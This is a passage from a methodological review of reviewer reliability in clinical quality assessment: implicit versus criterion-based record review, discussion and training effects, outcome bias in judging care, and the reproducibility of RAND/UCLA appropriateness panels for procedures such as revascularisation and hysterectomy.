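The same formula can also correct for noise when comparing two groups of reviewers. Dividing the ICC between the groups by the square root of the product of their own ICCs gives a rough correlation between the noise-free parts of their scores. For overall care, this correlation is about 0.88 for doctors and nurses and 0.49 for doctors and audit staff. Hutchinson and colleagues attribute the low agreement between professions to reviewers looking at different aspects of care, but noise within each profession could account for most of the disagreement between doctors and nurses about overall care. Their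 explanation fits initial management better, where the corrected correlation is about 0.64. These estimates are uncertain because the ICCs come from different sets of records and some comparisons used the average of two doctors.

### Comparing hospitals

In the second part of their study, Hutchinson and colleagues had doctors review 1,565 records of patients with COPD or heart failure at 20 hospitals, again using both methods. Criterion scores were generally high at every hospital, while implicit scores varied more between hospitals.

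This could mean the checklist was too easy. The researchers had asked specialists which criteria were essential, and most hospitals probably do what specialists consider essential. A list that nearly every hospital passes can show that basic care took place, but it is of little use for ranking them.

The wider variation in implicit scores may have come from differences between the reviewing doctors rather than between the hospitals. Each hospital had one reviewer for COPD and another for heart failure, both from its own staff, so a low score could reflect either poor care or a harsh reviewer. Hutchinson and colleagues report that the written comments supported the scores, but the same doctors gave the scores and wrote the comments.

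In the earlier nine-hospital data, the two methods gave different comparisons of hospitals with low and high death rates. For COPD, doctors' implicit scores averaged 8.6 out of 10 at the low-mortality hospitals and 7.2 at the high-mortality ones (p = 0.012), while their criterion scores were almost equal, at 78% and 77%. For heart failure, criterion scores were higher at the low-mortality hospitals, at 78% against 71% (p = 0.016), but implicit scores were slightly higher at the high-mortality ones. A researcher using only implicit review could have concluded that better care goes with fewer deaths in COPD but not in heart failure, while one using only criteria could have concluded the reverse. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the report contains many such comparisons. In the 20-hospital study, neither method's scores were clearly related to death rates.

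### Judgment with written reasons

In the structured judgement method, reviewers apply their own expert standards but must give reasons for each score. In the version Hutchinson and colleagues published in 2013, trainers told reviewers to state their opinions explicitly. The reviewers practised on one record in pairs with a tutor, then all judged another record and compared their comments in a group.

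One reviewer gave the lowest score to the care of a woman with heart failure. A checklist might have caught several of the faults, such as missing blood gas tests and no record of oxygen treatment. The reviewer also called her diuretic dose "pitiful" and objected that staff had neither treated the heart failure adequately nor recognised that she might be dying. If she was dying, the reviewer wrote, they should have made her comfortable and called her family. Few checklists would cover both treating the heart failure and caring for her if she was dying.

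To see whether reviewers could work this way, two researchers classified the comments on 119 patients who had died. Of the 724 comments that contained a judgment, 83% stated it explicitly and the rest implied it. The comments also matched the scores. Records with the lowest score had about four negative comments for every positive one, and those with the highest score had 21 positive comments for every negative one.

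This match shows that reviewers could explain their scores, but not that another reviewer would have agreed. For example, after scoring each child's care, the emergency physicians rated how likely they would be to want the same doctor for their own child. When the researchers averaged the two physicians' answers, the correlation between the scores and these ratings was 0.95. When they compared one physician's scores with the other's ratings, it was only 0.36 or 0.47.

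Written reasons are still useful when reviewers disagree. If one reviewer gives a 2 because staff never considered intensive care and another gives a 5 without mentioning it, a third person can check the notes and decide whether the omission was serious, which they couldn't do from the scores alone. However, reviewers made an explicit judgment in only 61% of their comments on records with the lowest score, compared with 93% for those rated satisfactory. Hutchinson and colleagues suggest that some reviewers may have felt uncomfortable criticising very poor care, or may have thought that a missing test needed no further comment.

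### When to use criteria and when to use judgment

With explicit criteria, a doctor who objects to a score can see which item caused it and argue that the item is wrong or did not apply. A reviewer's overall impression is much harder to challenge. Explicit criteria also allow nurses or audit staff to review large numbers of records. Criteria work best where strong evidence supports a clear rule. For example, a patient who breathes poorly and has acidic blood needs help with breathing, so it makes sense to always check whether such patients received it.

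But strong evidence may also help reviewers agree without explicit criteria. Hutchinson and colleagues cite a study by Hofer in which the reliability of a single structured implicit review was 0.46 for diabetes and 0.26 for COPD. Hofer's team thought the stronger evidence for diabetes might explain the difference. If that is right, reviewers least need explicit criteria for the conditions where good criteria are easiest to write.

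Judgment is more useful for unusual patients. A standard drug may be wrong for someone with failing kidneys, and a doctor who rightly withholds it will fail a simple criterion. The people who write the criteria can add exceptions, and Hutchinson and colleagues describe British methods that allow for patient preferences and the severity of the illness. But each exception requires more clinical judgment from reviewers, which reduces the savings from using cheaper staff.

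Exceptions don't help with a fault that nobody thought to list. Rubrics for training AI models have the same problem. Mohammed and colleagues, cited by Hutchinson and colleagues, studied stroke care at four hospitals with very low death rates and four with very high ones. They found that orders not to resuscitate had an unexpected influence on outcomes, and suggested that only expert implicit review would have revealed it.

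Many of the faults in the nine-hospital study would also be hard to put on a checklist. Reviewers judged care unsatisfactory in more than 100 reviews, but few of these described a single clear adverse event. More often, small shortcomings continued through the stay and together put the patient at risk. A checklist could record several of them but would not show that they were connected. Sometimes a new team noticed an earlier mistake and corrected it, and the reviewer rated the care satisfactory overall.

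Explicit criteria are usually the better choice for a large audit of a common illness, when each record gets one review and there is good evidence about treatment. They can also be enough for comparing groups of hospitals. Hutchinson and colleagues cite work by Keeler and colleagues in which explicit and implicit review gave similar ratings to the same hospitals. Implicit review is better for an individual death or a complicated patient, if the hospital can afford several reviewers and asks them to write down their reasons.

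In some studies, nurses use explicit criteria to flag records, and physicians then review the flagged records using their own judgment. This saves physicians' time, but they may never see a record with a fault that the criteria do not cover. They may also judge a record more harshly if they know that a nurse has flagged it. A hospital can check for both problems by mixing in some unflagged records without telling the physicians which ones they are.

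## Controlled tests of discussion, training and outcome knowledge

### Discussion between two reviewers

Hospitals often ask two reviewers to discuss a record, so that one can point out something the other missed and both can reconsider. In an experiment measuring how much this improves agreement, 13 physicians completed 741 structured implicit reviews of 95 records. The patients had all developed serious laboratory abnormalities in hospital, such as kidney failure or high blood potassium. The physicians first rated alone how far medical care had caused the problem and how good the care leading up to it had been. Then they discussed the record in pairs, cleared up factual discrepancies and rated it again.

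The researchers compared each physician's ratings with those of their discussion partner and with those of physicians from a different discussion.

| Judgment | Compared with | Reliability before discussion | Reliability after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality of care | Partner | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Overall quality of care | Physician in another pair | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Whether care caused the problem | Partner | 0.46 | 0.71 |
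| Whether care caused the problem | Physician in another pair | 0.36 | 0.40 |

A hospital with only one pair of reviewers would be wrong to conclude from the rise from 0.35 to 0.58 that discussion had made their judgments of quality much more reliable. The variance in the ratings before discussion has three parts. Physicians in different pairs have only the record in common, so their reliability of 0.14 is the share of variance that comes from real differences between records. Partners also share whatever view of a record they have formed together, which accounts for 0.35 − 0.14 = 0.21. The remaining 0.65 is individual to each physician. The variance after discussion can be divided in the same way.

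| Source of variance in ratings of quality | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between records | 14% | 17% |
| Views that only the two partners share | 21% | 41% |
| Individual opinion and error | 65% | 42% |

Discussion reduced the share due to individual reviewers by 23 percentage points, but 20 of those points shifted to views shared only by the two partners. Another pair reviewing the same record would have been almost as likely to reach a different verdict as if there had been no discussion.

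The physicians in each pair probably compromised, or one gave way to the other, more often than they corrected each other's factual mistakes. Correcting mistakes should have moved different pairs towards the same facts and so raised agreement between pairs, but that agreement rose by only 0.03 for quality and 0.04 for causation. Griffey and colleagues warn that group reviews are vulnerable to dominant members and to pressure to conform.

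Partners agreed better with each other (0.35) than with physicians in other pairs (0.14) even before they discussed a record, presumably because they had picked up each other's standards while working together. This fits Hanskamp-Sebregts and colleagues' explanation for the high kappas of small review teams.

The same doubt applies to other studies that report large gains in agreement after reviewers reconsidered their ratings. In *A framework to assess patient-reported adverse outcomes arising during hospitalization*, three reviewers judged 369 problems that patients had reported after leaving a Canadian hospital. Kappas for the three pairs of reviewers were 0.30, 0.33 and 0.14 at first, and 0.62, 0.76 and 0.67 after the reviewers rated cases again. The later kappas measure agreement among these three colleagues. Testing whether their verdicts had also become less dependent on who gave them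 would require a fourth reviewer from outside the group.

### Discussion in larger panels

A panel of ten might correct its members' mistakes better than a pair. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, tested this with research grant applications, which experts also judge on a loosely defined scale. They recruited 42 people with experience reviewing for the US National Institutes of Health and formed four panels of 8 to 12, which worked from the same pool of 25 cancer research applications. In each panel, three members scored an application in advance from 1 (best) to 9. The panel then discussed the half of its applications with the best average scores, and every member gave each of these a final score.

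Pier and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which resembles kappa but allows for more than two raters and for missing scores.

| Scores | Agreement within panels | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Three assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.090 | 0.231 |
| Three assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.553 | 0.095 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.665 | −0.052 |

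The within-panel figures compare individual reviewers, and the between-panel figures compare the panels' averages. Before discussion, agreement within panels was 0.090. From this, the Spearman-Brown formula predicts that averages of three reviewers would agree at 0.23, which almost exactly matches the between-panel figure. After discussion, agreement within panels was 0.553, from which the formula predicts agreement of 0.79 between panels. The panels' averages agreed at only 0.095 because the reviewers in a panel were no longer independent.

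Recordings of the meetings show how panels drifted apart. For one application, the three assigned reviewers in one panel averaged 3.0 before the meeting, and each announced a score of 4 after the discussion. The chair then remarked that the panel had raised serious concerns and that 4 was still a very good score, and all three reviewers changed to 5. In another panel, the assigned reviewers averaged 3.0 both before and after discussion. Pier and colleagues counted 71 moments, lasting about half an hour in total, when reviewers justified or challenged a score. These exchanges help reviewers agree on what a score means, but each panel works this out separately.

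Part of the fall in agreement between panels may come from how applications were chosen for discussion. Each panel discussed only applications to which its own reviewers had given good preliminary scores. Two panels that discussed the same application had therefore probably started with similar scores, and a fresh set of scores would probably have differed more even without a meeting. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points (p = 0.051). This is good evidence that discussion did not bring the panels closer together, but weaker evidence that it drove them apart. Pier and colleagues also describe a Finnish study by Fogelholm and colleagues, which randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels and gave both the same 65 applications. Discussion did not improve reliability in that study either.

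### Consensus or an average

A hospital with two physicians per record could have them discuss it before averaging their scores, or have them rate it separately. The variance shares from the experiment with 13 physicians allow a rough comparison. Averaging two partners' ratings after discussion halves the individual share from 42% to 21% but leaves the share from the partners' common view at 41%, so the reliability is 17 / (17 + 41 + 21), or 0.22. For two physicians who don't work together and never discuss the record, the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.25.

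| Physicians per record | Pairs who discuss, then average | Independent ratings, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

Differences this small could be due to chance. Discussion takes extra time, and there is no sign here that it improves reliability. It also makes reliability look far higher than it is, because putting the partners' agreement of 0.58 into the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.73 for the average of two reviewers instead of 0.22.

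Tuijn, Van Den Bergh and colleagues (2014), in *Experimental studies to improve the reliability and validity of regulatory judgments*, found a better result for discussion than the other experiments did. Dutch health care inspectors' judgments became more reliable and more valid after a consensus meeting. The results may differ because a meeting of all the people who will be judging can give them a single standard, while separate pairs or panels develop several. The inspectors may also have improved with practice, since Tuijn and colleagues compared their judgments before and after the meeting. Adding more inspectors also improved reliability and validity, as expected from averaging.

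Reviewers may still apply different standards after discussing a case together. In *Anonymous group peer review in surgery morbidity and mortality conference*, an average of 49 surgeons and trainees gave anonymous verdicts on each of 22 cases after group discussion at hospital meetings about deaths and complications. On average, 50% of them saw some problem with quality in a case, with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points between cases. These figures imply that two people chosen at random would have agreed on whether there was a problem in about 61% of cases, a kappa of about 0.2. Anonymity may help explain why they differed so much more than reviewers who had to announce their scores to a panel. Trainees were more likely than senior surgeons to see a problem with a physician's care, but senior surgeons were more likely to rate care as controversial or inappropriate.

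Discussion is still useful for checking facts, and a hospital can use it while keeping independent ratings. In a study that Griffey and colleagues quote as an example of good reporting, two physicians first completed their forms separately. They then met to check that they had found and understood the relevant information, and marked any judgment they changed. A hospital that keeps both sets of answers can average the first set, correct clear factual errors and see how often one physician simply adopted the other's opinion.

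Research on grant review gives some idea of how many independent opinions to collect. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* cites Snell, who found that five evaluators offered the best trade-off, and Graves and colleagues, who found that reliability was greatest in panels of about ten. Neither number transfers directly to patient records, because the number of reviewers needed depends on how reliable one opinion is and how serious a mistake would be.

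### Training

Reviewers mostly train by learning definitions and practising on cases for which the trainers already have an answer. In one emergency department study that Griffey and colleagues describe, reviewers read earlier papers and a guide to the Global Trigger Tool, worked through teaching modules and judged standard cases. They had to find 80% of the adverse events in test batches before they could start. Griffey and colleagues explain that even experienced clinicians sometimes confuse an error with a harm, and that a team needs a common understanding of both.

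Few studies have directly tested whether such training improves agreement in record review. Researchers usually combine it with other measures. Hogan and colleagues, for example, gave their reviewers a day of training along with guidance and expert support, so it is impossible to tell how much the training contributed to their kappa of 0.45.

Evidence from other kinds of clinical judgment suggests a modest benefit. *Reducing interrater variability and improving health care* (2012) pooled 57 studies of attempts to improve agreement among health professionals. Training raised agreement by an average of 0.09, a better instrument by 0.13, and the two together by 0.10. Adding training is unlikely to make a better instrument less effective. The three figures come from different studies, with different tasks and raters, so their order may mean little. The largest gain (0.52) came from improving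 highly technical instruments, which have little in common with a form for judging care.

A hospital can compare the cost of training its reviewers with the cost of adding another reviewer. If training raised the reliability of a single review from 0.27 to 0.36, it would be worthwhile, but averaging the ratings of two untrained reviewers would give 0.43. Training costs less per record when each reviewer reads hundreds of records, and a hospital can both train its reviewers and average their ratings.

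Tuijn and colleagues tested a revised form in a randomised experiment with the Dutch inspectors and found no improvement in reliability or validity.

Training can have a much larger effect when raters have detailed rules to learn. Researchers who summarise clinical trials first use a standard tool with written guidance to assess each trial for features that could bias its results. People learning to judge whether a doctor should have called intensive care sooner have no comparably detailed rules. In a comparison of inexperienced raters assessing trials, those with intensive, standardised training agreed better with a reference assessment than the others. Their kappa was higher by 0.52 for how the trial dealt with missing results, and by 0.30 for whether staff could have foreseen which treatment the next patient would get.

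Psychologists who study ratings of job performance have developed a similar approach, called frame-of-reference training. The trainer explains which aspects of the work to rate and gives examples of good, average and poor performance. Trainees then rate prepared cases and compare their scores with those of experts. Researchers judge the training by the trainees' accuracy, meaning how close their scores on prepared cases come to the experts' scores.

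Accuracy against expert ratings is a stricter test than agreement between trainees, because two trainees who make the same mistake will agree but both score badly. It assumes, however, that the experts are right. Trainers can write a prepared case to show a level of performance they have chosen in advance. A hospital record has no correct rating set in advance, and trainers who pick practice records on which experts agree will leave out the kind of record on which reviewers most often differ. A reviewer who passes the test may therefore do no better than before on disputed cases.

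### The same care with a different outcome

Trainers can also warn reviewers not to let a patient's outcome influence their view of the care. Caplan and colleagues measured how strong that influence is, using 21 anesthesiology case summaries in which the patient had been harmed, covering eight types of complication. For each case they wrote a second version that differed only in the outcome, changing a temporary injury to a permanent one or a permanent injury to a temporary one. They divided the original and altered cases at random and asked 112 practising anesthesiologists whether the care had been appropriate.

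The anesthesiologists were about 30% more likely to judge care substandard when the injury was severe. The care in each pair of summaries was identical, so worse care cannot explain the difference. It might explain why reviewers of real records find more negligence in fatal injuries.

A survey of several hundred physicians found that the outcome had much less effect. Researchers gave them seven written cases about malpractice in primary care, each with quotations from the medical experts on both sides, and asked whether the patient should have been referred to a specialist. Some cases were altered versions of others. The physicians' answers varied little with the outcome but a lot with how the patient had first appeared to the doctor.

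The wording of the question may account for part of the contrast, because "Should this patient have been referred?" is about the choice the doctor faced, while "Was the care appropriate?" is about the whole episode. But the physicians in the survey also knew that every case came from a malpractice dispute, which may have made them suspicious whatever the outcome. In the three cases taken unaltered from closed claims, 47%, 78% and 88% of the primary care physicians said they would have decided differently from the doctor who was sued.

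Knowing how a decision turned out can affect reviewers' ratings even when they believe it should not. Baron and Hershey (1988) asked people to evaluate decisions about medical matters or gambles with money. Participants understood that they had all the relevant information available to the decision-maker, so the outcome could tell them nothing more about the quality of the choice. They still rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good and, in the gambles, when the rejected option turned out badly. They did this even though those who were asked said that outcomes should not count. Part of the reason may be that a bad outcome makes the arguments against a choice come to mind more easily. A reviewer who knows that a patient died of sepsis will notice each early sign of infection, and may forget how many other patients with those signs had something minor.

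### Why outcomes are easier to agree on

Reviewers agree better on patients' outcomes than on how staff managed their care, which makes outcomes tempting to use. *Peer review of the quality of care* (1997) compared the two kinds of judgment in the records of 313 frail older patients from eight sites of an American managed-care programme. The researchers randomly assigned 180 records to two reviewers each: two geriatricians (doctors who specialise in older people), two geriatric nurse practitioners, or one of each. The other 133 records each went to one reviewer. The reviewers used a structured implicit form to judge the process of care (how staff had managed it) and the outcome (how the patient had fared), both overall and for eight conditions such as arthritis.

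Five of the outcome measures had a reliability above 0.40, but none of the process measures did. The researchers identified three reasons for the low agreement on process. Reviewers had trouble telling well-managed patients from badly managed ones, some reviewers were consistently harsher than others, and doctors and nurse practitioners had systematically different standards. A hospital can adjust the scores to correct for harshness and profession, but not for the difficulty of telling patients apart, because the scores contain little information about differences in care if the records look much alike to reviewers.

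*Peer review of the quality of care* recommends more emphasis on outcomes, more structured forms and averaging the judgments of several reviewers. Emphasizing outcomes would raise agreement, but partly because reviewers would be judging something other than the decision. Two reviewers can easily agree that an old woman's arthritis got worse without knowing whether her doctor chose the right treatment. For classifying diagnostic mistakes, a commentary on a website of AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on health care quality, instead recommends withholding the outcome from reviewers and having an independent panel assess the process of care. It notes that radiologists who know what happened to a patient read the same chest X-ray differently from those who don't. Withholding the outcome is the better approach for judging decision quality, even though it relies on the judgments on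 which reviewers agree least.

### What hiding the outcome does

In the earlier example of a shared bias, every reviewer took 20 points off for a bad outcome unrelated to the care, which raised the ICC from 0.50 to 0.59. Suppose that without this deduction, the average score from many reviewers would equal the true quality of care. The table shows how agreement and accuracy change when the hospital hides the outcome from reviewers.

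| Reviews averaged | Reliability, outcome shown | Reliability, outcome hidden | Correlation with quality, outcome shown | Correlation with quality, outcome hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.89 |
| No limit | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.00 |

Reviewers agree less but judge more accurately when the hospital hides the outcome from them. The improvement in accuracy grows as the hospital adds reviewers, because averaging more judgments does not remove the deduction that all reviewers make when they know the outcome. A hospital that chose its method by agreement alone would therefore show reviewers the outcome and get less accurate judgments.

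Hiding the outcome does not necessarily lower agreement. If half of the reviewers took off 40 points for a bad outcome and the others took off nothing, the average deduction would still be 20, but the reviewers would disagree about every patient who did badly. The ICC with the outcome shown would be 0.43, and a single score would correlate only 0.55 with quality. Hiding the outcome would then improve both agreement and accuracy. Whether it raises or lowers agreement in practice depends on how much reviewers differ in how much a bad outcome lowers their scores, which the average effect in the anesthesia experiment does not show.

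The effect also depends on which records the hospital reviews. If every patient died, a bias that lowers each score by the same amount makes the care look worse than it was but does not raise the ICC, because the differences between records stay the same. For this reason, a high kappa or ICC is more suspect when the records include both deaths and recoveries than when they include only deaths.

One argument for telling reviewers the outcome is that notes are incomplete, and an unexpected death can be a clue that staff missed something they did not write down. It can also prompt a reviewer to look again at an overlooked abnormal result. But searching these records more closely than those of patients who recovered is itself a source of bias. Reviewers also need to know the outcome to answer some questions, such as whether an injury was preventable.

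A hospital can avoid most of the bias from knowing the outcome by splitting the review in two. The reviewer first reads the notes up to the decision and scores it, then reads the rest and judges whether care caused any harm, without changing the first score. Someone has to prepare the shortened notes and remove later entries that reveal the outcome. Where the notes stop can also hint at a bad outcome, unless the hospital cuts some records at decisions that turned out well.

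## Replicated expert panels under the RAND/UCLA method

In the RAND/UCLA appropriateness method, a panel of doctors rates whether a procedure would be right for each of hundreds or thousands of patient descriptions. Researchers then match a real patient to one of the descriptions and check whether the panel would have recommended what the patient's doctor did. The panel gives its ratings before any particular patient is involved, so the outcome can't influence them.

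Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed the method in the 1980s. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) explain that doctors must make decisions about many kinds of patient whom no randomised trial has covered. They call a procedure appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeds its expected harm by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, regardless of cost. Overuse means performing a procedure that is inappropriate for the patient, and underuse means not performing one that is necessary.

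### Rating the scenarios

Researchers begin by reviewing the evidence on the procedure, which takes at least six months of work if no earlier review exists. Meanwhile, clinicians list scenarios that combine symptoms, medical history and test results. In one scenario, a patient has severe angina (chest pain from poor blood supply to the heart) despite the best drug treatment. Two coronary arteries are narrowed, the heart pumps less strongly than normal, a stress test is very positive, and the risk of surgery is low to moderate. Each patient should fit only one scenario, and the procedure should be equally suitable for everyone who fits it. Lists have ranged from about 200 scenarios for gallbladder removal to more than 3,000 for cataract surgery.

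A panel usually has nine members, though 7 to 15 can work. The members first rate every scenario alone at home, from 1 (the harms greatly outweigh the benefits) to 9 (the benefits greatly outweigh the harms). They are asked to imagine an average patient, treated by an average doctor in an average hospital. Once they are used to the task, they rate 150 to 200 scenarios an hour.

The panel then meets for a day or two. Each member receives a form showing their own first ratings and the distribution of the whole panel's ratings. A moderator focuses the discussion on scenarios with widely spread ratings, to find out whether the members really disagree or were picturing different patients. If they were picturing different patients, they can split the scenario or clarify a definition. Everyone then rates all the scenarios again individually, and the moderator does not press for consensus.

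If the panel does not disagree, a scenario counts as appropriate when the median of these second ratings is 7 to 9, and as inappropriate when it is 1 to 3. All other scenarios count as uncertain. A panel of nine is usually said to disagree when at least three members rate the scenario 1 to 3 and at least three rate it 7 to 9.

Suppose a panel rates angioplasty, in which a cardiologist widens a narrowed artery from the inside, for the angina patient described above. The panel has the same mix of specialties as an actual American one, but the ratings are invented.

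| Panellists | Second ratings |
|---|---|
| Three cardiologists who perform angioplasty | 8, 8, 9 |
| One cardiologist who does not | 7 |
| Two general internists | 6, 7 |
| Three heart surgeons | 2, 3, 4 |

In order, the ratings are 2, 3, 4, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9. The median is 7, and only two ratings are in the lowest third of the scale, so angioplasty is rated appropriate. If the surgeon who gave a 4 had given a 3, the median would still be 7, but with three low ratings and five high ones, the panel would be in disagreement and the verdict would change to uncertain.

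Researchers in Madrid designed a newer rule that works for panels of any size. When they compared it with the usual rule, they found that it also softened the sharp boundaries between 3 and 4 and between 6 and 7. The newer rule measures the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles of the ratings, and the panel disagrees if this distance exceeds

2.35 + 1.5 × (distance from 5 to the midpoint between the two percentiles)

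With the surgeon's 3, the percentiles are 4.2 and 7.6, 3.4 points apart. Their midpoint is 5.9, which is 0.9 above the middle of the scale, so the limit is 2.35 + 1.5 × 0.9 = 3.70. Because 3.4 is below this limit, the panel does not disagree under this rule, and angioplasty stays appropriate. In tests on real and simulated panels, the two rules rarely gave different results.

"Uncertain" can therefore mean that nine doctors all see benefits and harms as evenly balanced, or that they hold strong and opposite views. Publishing only the verdict hides this difference.

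To measure underuse, the panel then rates whether the procedure is necessary in the scenarios it found appropriate. A procedure is necessary if it offers a reasonable chance of a benefit that is not small and failing to offer it would be improper care. To be classed as necessary, it needs a median rating of at least 7 on this second scale, again without disagreement.

### Three panels for each procedure

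In *The Reproducibility of a Method to Identify the Overuse and Underuse of Medical Procedures*, Shekelle, Kahan and colleagues (1998) tested whether different panels would give the same verdicts. They set up three separate panels for coronary revascularisation (angioplasty or bypass surgery) and three for hysterectomy. They chose each panel's nine members by stratified random sampling from experts nominated by specialist societies. All three panels for a procedure rated the same scenarios.

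The last two columns of the table are estimated from the published agreement rates and kappas. The tetrachoric correlation is better than kappa for comparing agreement on rare verdicts with agreement on common ones.

| Verdict | Agreement between panels | Three-way kappa | Share of scenarios given this verdict | Tetrachoric correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revascularisation inappropriate | 94 to 96% | 0.52 | about 6% | 0.83 |
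| Revascularisation necessary | 92 to 93% | 0.83 | about 34% or 66% | 0.97 |
| Hysterectomy inappropriate | 70 to 88% | 0.51 | about 36% or 64% | 0.73 |

After allowing for how few revascularisation scenarios were inappropriate, the panels agreed better about overuse of revascularisation than about overuse of hysterectomy. The kappas for the two are similar because that rarity lowers kappa for revascularisation. The difference in agreement fits Fitch and colleagues' explanation that doctors have much stronger evidence about revascularisation than about hysterectomy. Rarity also partly explains why kappa was lower for overuse of revascularisation than for underuse, but the panels still seem to have agreed better on which patients needed the procedure than on which should not have it.

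Shekelle and colleagues then applied each panel's criteria to patients who had undergone the procedures. The proportion of cases classified as inappropriate varied by 100% depending on the panel, so measured overuse could be twice as high under one panel's criteria as under another's. The proportion classified as necessary varied by 20%.

Panels can agree on nearly every scenario and still produce such different rates, because patients are not spread evenly across the scenarios. Suppose two panels rate 1,000 scenarios and disagree about only one, but 4% of patients fit that one. If both panels find another 4% of patients inappropriate for the procedure, one panel will report 4% overuse and the other 8%.

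Shekelle and colleagues conclude that the criteria may be useful for comparing groups of patients but should not direct an individual's care on their own. A strict panel's criteria will tend to raise the rate of operations judged unnecessary at every hospital, so they distort comparisons between hospitals less than they distort an absolute claim, such as that 8% of a country's operations are unnecessary.

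### Why panels can agree better than reviewers of records

The panels' main advantage may be their size. If nine independent raters each had the reliability of the British physicians who judged preventability (0.27), their average rating would have a reliability of 0.77 by the Spearman-Brown formula. This lies between the estimated correlations for overuse of hysterectomy (0.73) and revascularisation (0.83). A single panellist judging overuse may therefore be no more reliable than a single physician reading a hospital record. The comparison is rough, because the method uses medians rather than averages and the correlations don't reflect differences in how strict the panels were.

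Averaging the panellists' ratings cannot fully explain why the panels agreed so closely on necessity. A correlation of 0.97 between panels of nine would require a single-rater reliability of more than 0.75, far higher than any found in the studies of preventable deaths. Doctors may find it easy to recognise the patients who clearly need a coronary procedure.

Standard scenarios also help panellists agree. All nine receive the same few facts, so none can miss an abnormal result buried in the notes or read a vague entry differently from the others. They also share a review of the evidence and written definitions of the terms.

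But some of the agreement comes from scenarios that matter little in practice. Researchers usually build the list by combining features in every possible way, which produces scenarios that doctors rarely or never see. In *Reproducibility of Measures of Overuse of Cataract Surgery by Three Physician Panels* (1999), the panels scored 2,894 scenarios and the researchers assigned 1,020 patients' charts to them, so at least 1,874 scenarios had no patient. If many of these are obvious cases, they widen the range of scenarios and raise measured agreement without making the patients in the charts any easier to judge.

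Panelists discuss the scenarios before their second rating, which could make them agree with each other but not with other panels. In pairs of reviewers, discussion mostly produced views that only the two partners shared. Shekelle and colleagues avoided mistaking agreement within a panel for reliability by comparing separate panels. Their panels also agreed with each other far better than did the grant review panels studied by Pier and colleagues, perhaps because a full list of scenarios varies much more than the applications that the grant panels chose to discuss.

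The meeting changes some verdicts. *Panellist Consistency in the Assessment of Medical Appropriateness* describes a panel of cardiologists and heart surgeons who rated 1,126 scenarios twice. Agreement rose between the rounds, and although most verdicts stayed the same, a significant number moved from equivocal to definite. Individual members were slightly inconsistent in their scoring, but the panel as a whole was very consistent, as one would expect when random errors cancel out. A single panel cannot show whether a second panel's discussion would have settled the equivocal scenarios the same way.

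### Specialists and mixed panels

The choice of panellists matters because averaging their ratings does not remove opinions they share. Fitch and colleagues report that panels from one specialty generally rate more scenarios appropriate than mixed panels do. Within mixed panels, the doctors who perform the procedure give the highest ratings, followed by doctors in related specialties and then primary care doctors.

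In the invented example, replacing the three surgeons with three more cardiologists who each gave an 8 would remove every low rating. The panel would look more reliable and angioplasty would be clearly appropriate under either rule, but neither change would be evidence that the surgeons had been wrong.

Doctors who perform a procedure may rate it highly because they know best what it can achieve. They may also have a professional or financial interest in it, or remember the patients it helped. It is impossible to tell from the ratings alone which of these explanations applies. Fitch and colleagues recommend panels of mixed specialties because several specialties usually take part in the decision, and they would choose members without conflicts of interest. They accept exceptions where one specialty decides alone. A Dutch panel on enlarged prostates, for instance, consisted only of urologists,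 because general practitioners in the Netherlands do not choose between the treatments.

Shekelle and colleagues drew their panels by the same procedure from the same nominations, so their kappas measure agreement between panels of the same kind with different members. Agreement between a panel of surgeons and a mixed panel could be much lower.

By 2001, researchers had run panels on coronary revascularisation in at least nine countries, but each group had adapted the American list of scenarios to local practice. They drew different boundaries between levels of heart function and used different numbers of categories for stress tests. The panels also differed in their mix of specialties. The American panel included two internists, while the Spanish one had none because internists in Spain do not take part in these decisions. If these two panels gave different verdicts on similar patients,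 the reason could be national opinion, the mix of specialties or the wording of the scenario.

A proper test of replication across countries would give the same scenarios to panels with the same mix of specialties. Even then, a difference between panels would not necessarily be an error, because the same operation can be appropriate in a country where surgeons have better results and inappropriate elsewhere. Fitch and colleagues therefore advise using a country's own criteria for its own patients, and for roughly the period in which the panel met.

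### Later trials and patients' outcomes

Scenario ratings have an advantage over judgments of preventability because later trials can test them. A panel met in 1984 to rate carotid endarterectomy, an operation that clears a narrowed artery in the neck to prevent strokes. Only one randomised trial existed at the time, and six more followed over the next 14 years. According to Fitch and colleagues, the trials confirmed the panel's ratings for 44 scenarios and refuted none.

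This is the strongest evidence for the method's validity, but those 44 scenarios covered only about 30% of the operations surgeons performed. The other 70% fell under scenarios the trials had not settled. Those scenarios may have been harder to judge, since trials often exclude patients who are very old or have several illnesses.

Another study followed patients for whom an American panel's criteria classed coronary revascularisation as necessary. Those who received it had lower mortality, after adjustment for other differences, and reported less angina than those who did not. The study was not randomised, so doctors may have avoided operating on the frailest patients for reasons not recorded in the data. The result supports the panel's view that these patients benefit as a group, but it provides little evidence on whether the panel distinguished correctly between "appropriate" and "necessary".

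Lawson, Gibbons and colleagues (2012) reviewed the methodological studies and reached the conclusion stated in their title, *The appropriateness method has acceptable reliability and validity for assessing overuse*. Shekelle was one of the four reviewers, so the review was not fully independent of the research it assessed. Whether the reliability is acceptable depends on how the method is used. A twofold range in the rate of overuse may be tolerable when a researcher compares hospitals by one set of criteria, but not when an insurer decides whether to pay for one patient's operation.

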